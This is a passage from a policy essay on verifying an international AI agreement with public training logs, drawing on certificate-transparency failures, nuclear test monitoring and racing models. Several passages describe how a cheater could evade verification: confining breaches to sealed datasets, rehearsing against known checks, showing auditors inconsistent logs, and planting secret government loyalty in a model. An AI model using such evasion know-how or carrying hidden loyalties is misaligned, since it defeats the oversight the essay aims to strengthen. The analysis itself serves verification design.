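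This case strongly supports the argument for outside analysts. Symantec had strong reasons to search properly and full access to its own records, yet outsiders quickly found certificates it had missed. This showed that the first audit was inadequate, although the outsiders did not find most of the certificates. Sleevi thought fuller logging might have revealed the problem sooner, and Google required Symantec to log all its new certificates from June 2016.

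Symantec's problems continued after they were exposed. On 19 January 2017, a message to a public newsgroup drew attention to another series of questionable certificates. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) explains that Symantec had let several organisations issue certificates without adequate oversight, and had known for some time about security failings at those organisations. Google scheduled its Chrome browser to stop trusting certificates from Symantec's old system by October 2018, and Symantec announced that it would sell its certificate business. Google could impose this penalty because it controlled the browser, but the parties to an AI agreement would have no such simple way to act on what the public found.

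### Breaches that nobody notices

A breach can also go unnoticed for months even when it is recorded in a public log. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued 12 unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare service that millions of devices use to find websites. Fina recorded them in the public logs, but the first public report that Cloudflare lists came on 1 September 2025, more than 18 months after the first certificate.

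Cloudflare should have been among the first to notice. It runs public logs and a monitoring service that warns customers about suspicious certificates. But its system failed to raise alerts for certificates issued to numerical addresses. The company also had not turned on alerts for all of its many domains, because the system's filters were not good enough to keep the alerts manageable.

Cloudflare misjudged two reports sent through its official reporting programme on 2 and 3 September. Later on 3 September, its staff saw a message on a public mailing list and replied within 34 minutes. Microsoft blocked the certificates that evening, and Fina had revoked them all by the next morning. Fina blamed an error during internal testing, and Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates.

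A website's owner knows which certificates it requested, but nobody outside a company has a similar list of the training runs the company should be doing. Each reader of an AI log would therefore have a harder job and less personal reason to do it. The parties could pay several unrelated groups to read each data centre's logs, and offer rewards for confirmed breaches. They could also use the record of public queries to find logs that nobody had examined. A cheater could use the same record to find neglected logs, so the parties should assign some readers at random.

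Specialists who read logs can miss records too. Li, Lin and colleagues (2021) reported in *The Invisible Side of Certificate Transparency* that even the smallest set of certificate logs a website owner needed to follow grew by about five million records, or 28 gigabytes, a day in 2018. Few website owners can process that much data, so many rely on outside monitoring services. Li and colleagues tested five such services on 6,000 websites and about three million certificates. None returned a complete list of certificates for every site, and for some sites even the combined results were probably incomplete.

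*Certificate Transparency Revisited* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that services in these earlier tests missed between 12.6% and 52.3% of the relevant certificates. If five services each missed 30% independently, only about 0.24% of certificates would escape all five, but that would still leave about 7,300 of three million unseen.

An attacker can also exploit a weakness in a popular tool. Sun and colleagues found that one service treated capital and small letters as different, so a false certificate for "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm" would not have appeared in a search for Facebook's usual address. They built a program that compares several services' results and investigates any differences. In trials on six services, it found 14 possible flaws.

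Groups that read AI logs could compare their results in the same way. The parties could also plant harmless breaches, known only to a few officials on both sides, and count how many groups found them. This would replace the invented 1% in the earlier calculation with a measurement, but only for the kinds of breach the parties had thought to plant.

Research on certificate logs also identifies ways a dishonest operator could mislead readers. *SoK* (2023), a survey of public logging systems, notes that monitors cannot be sure they have received every certificate. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) describes an attack in which a log operator issues a receipt for a certificate but never adds it to the log. Monitors will miss the certificate unless somebody shows them the receipt. An operator might also show different people different versions of the log, each consistent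 on its own. Readers of AI logs would therefore need to compare the fingerprints of their copies with each other and with the commitments the owner gave the verifier.

### Seismometers and satellite images

Private groups have also helped to monitor nuclear weapons. On 28 May 1986, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around each country's main nuclear test site. The NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) gives the purpose as showing that verification was no obstacle to a test ban. NRDC scientists were operating seismometers by late summer. *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (Cochran, 1987) describes the work as a demonstration of seismic verification inside each country. This kind of access had caused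 much trouble in 1963, but the scientists had it only because the host governments allowed it.

Scientific instruments in other countries can record a nuclear test without the testing country's permission. According to NSF (1996), the US government's science funding agency, one network in Kyrgyzstan and Kazakhstan could monitor about ten million square kilometres. Greg van der Vink of the seismology consortium IRIS called the official monitoring system only the "tip of the iceberg" and compared scientific stations to a global "neighborhood watch". A government can cut off access to its training logs, though it cannot stop seismic waves from crossing its border, so an AI agreement would have to count loss of access as a breach in itself.

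In the summer of 2021, outside analysts used satellite images to find missile silo fields in China. On 30 June, the Washington Post reported that researchers at the Middlebury Institute had identified about 119 silos under construction near Yumen. The Federation of American Scientists' *China Is Building A Second Nuclear Missile Silo Field* then described another field near Hami, 380 kilometres away, where construction had started less than five months earlier. The Arms Control Association's *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered* reports 110 silos near Hami and says a US Air Force research institute disclosed a possible third field on 12 August.

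Three groups had reported three sites in about six weeks. A first discovery can make others easier because it shows people what to look for. Similarly, if one analyst published the signs of a disguised run, everyone else could search every data centre's old training logs for them.

These discoveries are weaker evidence that outsiders would outperform official auditors. The US government may have known about the silos already. The Hami field also covers about 800 square kilometres, and no agreement required China to declare it. A forbidden run with a plausible label would be much harder to recognise, even with access to its log.

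### False accusations

More readers would also file more mistaken complaints, and investigators could miss a real breach among them, as Cloudflare nearly did. Rival companies might complain in bad faith, especially if an accusation alone could suspend a competitor's work.

Open evidence can help clear an innocent party. On 1 August 1986, instruments recorded a disturbance near the Soviet nuclear test site at Novaya Zemlya, at a time when the Soviet Union said it had stopped testing. Earthquakes are uncommon there, and regional data did not settle whether the disturbance was a nuclear test. Smith reports in *Geosciences* that records from more distant stations later showed it was an earthquake. With public training logs, neutral analysts could repeat an accuser's work and look for an innocent explanation in records the accuser had ignored.

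But even with good data, people can misuse the uncertainty that remains. Van der Vink and Paine examine the American and Soviet talks from 1982 to 1990 on verifying nuclear test limits. They conclude that opponents of a test ban misrepresented the uncertainties in US monitoring, and then falsely portrayed them as a fatal flaw in seismic verification.

An agreement could require each complaint to include the records and code behind it, so that others could reproduce the result before investigators spent time on it. Investigators could treat all complaints about the same anomaly as one case. A company that repeatedly made baseless accusations could lose the right to have a rival's computing job suspended, though it should still be free to publish its analysis. These measures would work best when the agreement's rules are precise.

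### Breaches inside the sealed database

Outside analysts would find it hardest to detect a breach whose evidence was in the sealed database. Plan A would seal "some" datasets and settings but does not specify which. That choice could determine whether the public can check the four rules discussed earlier.

| Rule | Evidence open to queries | Evidence that might be sealed |
|---|---|---|
| No neuralese | Code for the model's design | The number of times it repeats a block of layers |
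| No training pressure on written reasoning | The grader's code and the text it received | Datasets that teach the model to write misleading reasoning |
| No run above a compute limit | Chips and running time | The size of the model or its dataset, needed to cross-check the total |
| No use of a listed algorithm | Source code | The setting that switches the algorithm on |

A developer could also train a model to be secretly loyal to a government by adding suitable examples to a sealed dataset, and the code might be identical to an honest run's. The transparency plan says that publishing every step of training would practically eliminate hidden loyalties, but this claim is hard to reconcile with keeping some of the data sealed.

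Outsiders could still buy compute and test the model's behaviour, which might reveal a hidden loyalty if they happened to try the right situation. The parties could also have computers trusted by both sides search the sealed database and release only short answers, as in the facility described earlier. But those searches would need official approval, so a cheater could learn what they were and practise evading them.

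The earlier calculation, with its 60% ceiling, assumed that breaches invisible to outside analysts occurred at random. A cheater would choose one of them on purpose. Suppose analysts and auditors together would catch 95% of breaches that left public evidence, but only 10% of those confined to the sealed database. A cheater that could get what it wanted from a sealed dataset would then face a 10% chance of detection, below the 20% threshold for deterrence in the example.

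A massive illegal training run would be difficult to confine to sealed records. The party could conceal the data and some of the settings, but the run would still need code and would occupy many chips for days or weeks, and records of both would be open to queries. Outside analysts would therefore improve the chance of detection most for the large runs that the AI Futures Project had in mind, and much less for a small change to a dataset or a setting. To limit what a cheater could hide in sealed records, the parties should agree on a short list of what may be sealed, and no company or government should be able to add to it alone.

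## How openness changes what a cheater can gain

Publishing training logs lets outside analysts raise the chance of detection, but it also changes $G$, the gain from unnoticed cheating in the deterrence threshold $G/(G+L)$. A better algorithm found on monitored chips becomes less valuable to its inventor because rivals can copy it. Covert projects can use it too, which makes hidden chips more valuable.

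### When rivals can copy a discovery

The AI Futures Project's transparency plan illustrates the first effect with neuralese. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company could spend 20 to develop a neuralese model and then earn an extra 100 a year until a competitor had one.

If only government auditors see the research, competitors learn nothing from the audits. A company that keeps the method to itself for a year ends up 80 better off. Its competitors can work this out, so each has a reason to start its own programme in case the others already have. According to the plan, a company with such a programme may also try to convince the government that neuralese is less dangerous than it sounds. Officials would then get much of their information about the method from people who hope to profit from it.

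If the research is public, competitors will notice any serious attempt to develop neuralese. If they can copy it within two weeks, the inventor's head start is worth only about 4, and the inventor loses 16 on the project. Competitors also have no reason to research neuralese as a precaution, since they would see if anyone else began.

The inventor breaks even if copying takes about ten weeks. Reading the code might take a day, but a competitor then has to train its own model, which could take months. Competitors could shorten this delay by following the inventor's small experiments and starting their large runs at about the same time as the inventor. The plan's claim that they would share the advantage "immediately" is therefore too strong, but the delay might still be short enough to make the research unprofitable.

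The prospect of being copied does much less to deter a company from a banned practice. If neuralese is illegal, honest competitors cannot copy it, and a cheater that escapes detection keeps the whole advantage. Competitors also cannot copy the weights, the main product of a massive illegal training run, because weights stay secret even under total research transparency. Publication mostly reduces the reward for research that the parties want to discourage but have not banned, and barely reduces the reward for the secret training run described in the plan's paragraph on cheating.

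Some motives for legal AI research would also remain. One Plan A author expects many researchers to keep improving AI because they enjoy it, and companies could still profit from advances that enlarge the whole industry. A government would gain no lasting lead from an algorithm its rival could read, but a government with twice as many chips as its rival could still get more out of the algorithm.

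Copying also helps verification, because competitors looking for ideas would have a commercial reason to read each other's logs closely, even if they had no interest in catching cheats.

### What a covert project would get for free

The transparency plan compares four regimes that differ in how much information leaves the places where frontier research happens. The table gives the group's rough estimates of how much algorithmic progress would leak under the first three, and one co-author's estimates of how much safety-relevant information would reach outsiders.

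| Regime | What leaves the research site | Algorithmic progress leaked | Safety-relevant information available outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly everything except weights, some data and some settings | 67% | 90% |
| Filtered reports | Reports that both governments approve, weights for inference, and researchers going home | 47% | 40% |
| Sealed research sites | Weights for inference, and a periodic one-bit signal | 14% | 0% |
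| Halt to large-scale research | Chip declarations and the results of physical inspections | No new algorithms from large-scale research | No estimate |

Under filtered reports, auditors from both countries work alongside the researchers inside a guarded boundary. The group expects most leaks to come from researchers who leave the site remembering what they learned there. Sealed sites would prevent this by keeping researchers and auditors inside and cutting off their communications. The auditors could then say almost nothing about what they had seen, so everyone else would have to trust them.

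The estimate for total transparency is 67% rather than 100% because some progress comes from better datasets, and many of those would stay sealed. The group calls the estimates "very rough" and says its members are not security experts.

A co-author's essay defending the plan combines these estimates with the risk that someone steals model weights. It assumes that algorithms and data account for half of all progress and training compute for the other half. A thief who steals the weights gets the benefit of the compute that produced them. With a 10% leak of weights under total transparency, the share of all progress that a covert project could use is

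$$0.5 \times 67\% + 0.5 \times 10\% \approx 38\%$$

The equivalent totals are 24% for filtered reports and 7% for sealed sites. The essay's table mislabels the column containing the 67% as the share "defended". In both the arithmetic and the transparency plan, the figure is the share leaked. If the heading were right, total transparency would protect algorithms better than sealed research sites.

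The totals depend heavily on the assumption that algorithms and data account for half of progress. The total leak under full transparency would be about 56% if they accounted for 80%, and about 21% if they accounted for 20%. This is why the group wants to limit algorithmic progress and let legal developers advance mainly by using more chips, which are easier to guard than ideas. The disadvantage is the growing stock of "dry tinder" that would speed up a race if the agreement collapsed.

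By the rough approximation used earlier, a covert project with 500,000 chips would need about 14 years to do one year of the open race's work. If leaked progress spared it the same share of that work, it would need about 9 years under total transparency, 11 under filtered reports and 13 with sealed sites. These figures probably overstate how much the leaks would help, because legal developers would be working slowly and the project could not copy discoveries they had not yet made.

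The more useful comparison is between 9 years and 11, because researchers would carry many algorithms out of the data centres even if nobody published them. In this example, full publication shortens the delay the agreement achieves by about two years. That reduction is substantial, but much smaller than a comparison with perfect secrecy would suggest.

Publication might also help a covert project, which could train its own model to imitate the published reasoning of other models. A research data centre would release some 8 trillion tokens a year if its outgoing line carried only models' written reasoning.

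Even a modest amount of help could change a government's decision. Suppose that a covert project would gain 40 if it stayed hidden, lose 400 if others found it, and face a 15% chance of discovery. The project is worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below about 9%, so the government would not attempt it. If published algorithms double the gain to 80, that threshold rises to about 17%, and the project becomes worth attempting. Publishing the algorithms might also make cheating on monitored chips hopeless, which would give the government a second reason to move its cheating to hidden chips.

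### What a halt would change

A halt would give covert projects fewer new algorithms to copy. The most detailed proposal for one comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants nobody to build superintelligence until it is safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes banning training runs above $10^{24}$ operations and requiring approval and monitoring for runs above $10^{22}$. It would also bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. At the rate used earlier, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach the lower limit and five years to reach the upper one.

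Under a limit like this, inspectors could check most of what matters without reading anyone's code. But better algorithms would make a run of $10^{24}$ operations more capable each year, so Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on algorithms. That restriction would be much harder to verify, because researchers can run small experiments on few chips and may not need any to develop a new idea. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information and that the United States would give up its technological lead.

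A halt also makes it easier for a covert project to overtake legal developers, because they stop advancing. Under Plan A, the project copies more but has to overtake developers who are still advancing. The AI Futures Project prefers total transparency because it worries more about bad regulation than about covert projects, and thinks public research would help governments choose better rules. Someone who thinks hidden chips are the greater danger could accept all the group's leak estimates and still choose a different regime.

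### Does seeing a rival make developers race harder?

Several formal models examine what happens when competing developers learn more about each other. Their conclusions differ partly because developers in some models learn how capable a rival is, while in others they learn whether it has complied.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety, $s$, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins the race. Its AI succeeds with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ is the teams' enmity. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

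Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams.

| What each team knows | Enmity 1, maximum capability 2 | Enmity 0.5, maximum capability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

In both columns, the risk of disaster is lowest when capabilities are unknown. When they are public, the leading team's lead limits how much safety it can choose. If it is 0.3 ahead and enmity is 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. If it chose more safety, the second team could gain by cutting its own safety and overtaking it.

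This result is troubling for total transparency, which helps weaker companies catch up and so reduces the leader's margin. Transparency would also bring more companies to the frontier. In the first column, with public information, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 42% to 67%.

But the teams in this model have no agreement to comply with. They know each other's capabilities, and nobody can inspect a rival's safety measures or punish the rival for cutting them. The model is therefore a better guide to what might happen if an agreement collapsed after years of publication than to whether open logs would help enforce one. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

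Knowing a rival's capability can have the opposite effect when developers can respond to it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed of development at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm can therefore deter the other from racing by threatening to race in response.

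A delay in detecting cheating weakens that threat. Suppose a firm advances at speed 1 when it races and at speed $g$ when it develops safely, and its progress stays hidden for a time $L$. A firm that secretly races then builds up a lead of $L(1-g)$. If the safe speed is half of full speed and the delay is six months, the lead is three months of full-speed work. When the risk of disaster is low, the firms cannot sustain a safe pace, however short the delay. When the risk is high enough, they can sustain one however long the delay. In between, they can do so only if the delay is short.

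Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators, such as staff from METR, could shorten the delay by reporting on models before their release. They could report how far a company had got without publishing its algorithms. In this model, rivals need to know a company's rate of progress but not its code.

### Knowing whether a rival has stopped

*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by the same two economists (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), is about compliance. It models two firms that develop a dangerous technology until each decides to stop for good. The risk of disaster continues as long as either firm is still developing. When one firm stops, the other finds out only after a random delay. Each firm is also unsure whether its rival is rational or the kind that will never stop.

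The firms can avoid disaster either by stopping together at an agreed time or by having one stop first in the hope that the other follows once it hears the news. Faster news makes stopping first more attractive, because a rational rival will follow sooner. But it also means that a firm loses less by ignoring the agreed time and continuing until it has proof that its rival has stopped, and if both firms do this, neither stops.

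In one of the paper's numerical examples, each firm believes there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. The time units are abstract.

| Average delay before news of a stop arrives | What rational firms do |
|---|---|
| More than about 2.3 units | They may stop together or race forever |
| Between about 0.6 and 2.3 units | They always race, and disaster is certain |
| Less than about 0.6 units | Stopping first can pay, so endless racing becomes less likely |

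In this example, speeding up verification from slow to moderately fast would therefore make matters worse, though speeding it up further would make them better. Higher trust would remove this danger. If each firm put the chance that its rival was rational below about 5%, stopping first would not be worthwhile, however fast news travelled.

Clark, in *Import AI 468*, sums up the lesson as "trust, but verify" and compares it to nuclear arms control. That fits the results for very fast news, but the results for the middle range suggest that introducing verification only halfway is risky. An agreement could reduce this danger by penalising any party that was still training after the agreed date. The firms in the model face no such penalty and have no court or treaty to appeal to. They also cannot restart after stopping, though a real developer could. Fudenberg and Koh expect that allowing restarts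 would change the results, because the threat of resuming could discourage a rival from continuing.

Public logs would reveal large training runs quickly, because a run that used many chips would appear in the records while it was still going on. Using the logs to determine whether a company had stopped a particular kind of research would take much longer if experts first had to argue about what the research was.

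### Inspections that reveal too much to accept

A state may refuse inspections even if it has no violation to hide. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models a state that could secretly arm and a rival that wants to monitor it. An agreement is possible only if monitoring is likely enough to catch cheating that the first state complies, and reveals so little else that the rival would rather keep the agreement than use the information to attack or win an arms race.

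The two states can agree if the least access that would deter cheating exposes few other secrets, but if it exposes too much, no level of openness makes an agreement possible. In the model, monitoring sometimes misses a violation but never raises a false alarm, which is too optimistic for any realistic system for checking AI logs.

Coe and Vaynman find this conflict in several historical cases. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the Gulf War, although it had suspended its programmes by 1996. Its government believed the United States would use what the inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured other countries, which contributed to the war in 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that could have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it wanted to be sure Germany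 stayed weaker. The powers were most successful at limiting large warships, which their spies could count without anyone's permission.

How much an inspection exposes depends on what else is at the site. Verifying a ban on producing nuclear material requires visits to a few large plants, but verifying a ban on turning it into weapons could require searches of many military bases. Inspecting large training runs is more like visiting the plants, while inspecting small experiments is more like searching the bases. If an army developed targeting software in the same data centre as a large training run, public logs could reveal the army's capabilities as well as any breach of the agreement. Keeping military work on separate, confidentially monitored chips would reduce that problem, but outside analysts could not check those chips.

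Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to harm a closed state more than one with a free press and civilian-owned sites. By that reasoning, China would risk more than the United States by opening its data centres, but the United States would give away more valuable algorithms, at least while its companies were ahead. Under identical rules, the two governments would lose different things, and each could plausibly claim to be giving up more.

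### Other costs of publishing research

A company that pays for safety research under total transparency has to share the results with its competitors. Suppose a study costs 10 and would be worth 3 to each of ten companies. It would be worth 30 to the industry, but no company would pay 10 for something worth 3 to it. The essay by Plan A's co-author proposes large subsidies for this kind of work, and in this example a subsidy of slightly more than 7 would make the study worthwhile for a single company. The requirement to spend a minimum share of compute on published safety research, described earlier, would also help.

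The co-author also suggests a temporary patent on safety techniques, which would let the inventor release more capable models than its rivals. This would reward useful work with an exemption from one of the agreement's limits, so competitors would have a reason to relabel ordinary improvements as safety techniques.

Companies might also avoid research that could make them look bad, such as testing whether a model deceives its users, if everyone would see the results. The transparency plan warns that this could lead to "safety theater", and says that researchers might be more candid if only auditors and a few other companies saw their results. Outsiders could buy compute and run some of the missing tests. The parties could also require a standard set of tests for every model, so that companies couldn't skip the ones that might embarrass them.

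The leading companies would lose many of their most valuable secrets, and might have a legal claim to compensation. One proposal is to require them to publish their methods as patents, so that competitors could read about a method but could not use it for a fixed period. This would preserve some of the companies' income but lose the main incentive effect. In the neuralese example, a one-year patent would give the inventor back its full 100. A covert project would ignore the patent, so only honest competitors would be unable to use the method.

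According to *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026), Baik and Kim showed in 2025 that two rival firms could both choose to commit in advance to disclosing their research spending. But a company's spending is far less sensitive than its code.

The AI Futures Project expects the leading companies and large parts of the US executive branch to oppose total transparency, since governments rarely want to give a rival information it could use against them. One reader argued that the financial and strategic incentives against it are too strong to overcome without much deeper international cooperation. A co-author replied that total transparency is the best option but not essential to Plan A, which would also work with filtered reports. If so, official auditors alone should be enough to deter cheating, and public scrutiny would add a margin of safety.

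Resistance might weaken when a country gets a new leader or faces social unrest. According to its New Books Network page, Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that the uncertainty caused by such domestic political changes can make arms control possible. Even then, a government might accept inspection but not publication.

### Checks that reveal only compliance

The parties could instead use confidential checks, in which a sealed facility examines the records and releases only a verdict. Coe and Vaynman's model strongly supports this approach. In the model, if monitoring reveals only whether a state is complying, the two states can always find an agreement that both prefer to an arms race, however tempting it is to cheat. The monitoring does not have to be perfect. A sealed facility that leaked nothing and had a 30% chance of catching a breach would be enough to deter the cheater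 with a 20% threshold.

A confidential check covers only the properties that the parties have agreed to test. In the dispute over Astra, it could have confirmed the number of loops or the model's depth, but it could not have revealed that a different property mattered more. The cheater would also know which checks to expect and could practise evading them. Since the inventor of a better algorithm would keep it secret, companies would again have a reason to research neuralese and lobby for permission to use it.

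Even a short verdict can reveal something useful to a competitor. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* analyses warnings that reach both the public and a rival but contain no technical instructions or direct measurements of performance. If a sealed facility announced that a company had failed a check for dangerous capabilities, other companies would learn that somebody had found a way to produce such capabilities.

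Confidential checks would also not fully protect algorithms. The checks themselves would leak very little, but researchers could still leak algorithms by changing jobs, talking to friends or working for a foreign intelligence service. Only something like the sealed sites would prevent that, and it would require researchers to live in isolation for long periods.

Delayed publication, a compromise between immediate publication and secrecy, could combine the disadvantages of both. If companies published their algorithms after six months, the inventor in the neuralese example would earn 50 from its head start. The research would cost 20, so the inventor would still profit and would go ahead. A covert project would get the algorithm six months late, which would hardly matter if the project was expected to take ten years.

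It may work better to publish only the records that reveal little a cheater could use, and to check source code confidentially. The number of chips, the running time and a list of related jobs are the main evidence of compliance with a compute limit, and they reveal little about how an algorithm works. A random sample of grader inputs would help outsiders check the rule against training pressure on written reasoning, while giving a covert project much less text to imitate than the full record would. But source code is the main evidence of compliance with the bans on neuralese and on listed algorithms, so outside analysts would be least able to help with the two rules whose wording is most open to dispute.
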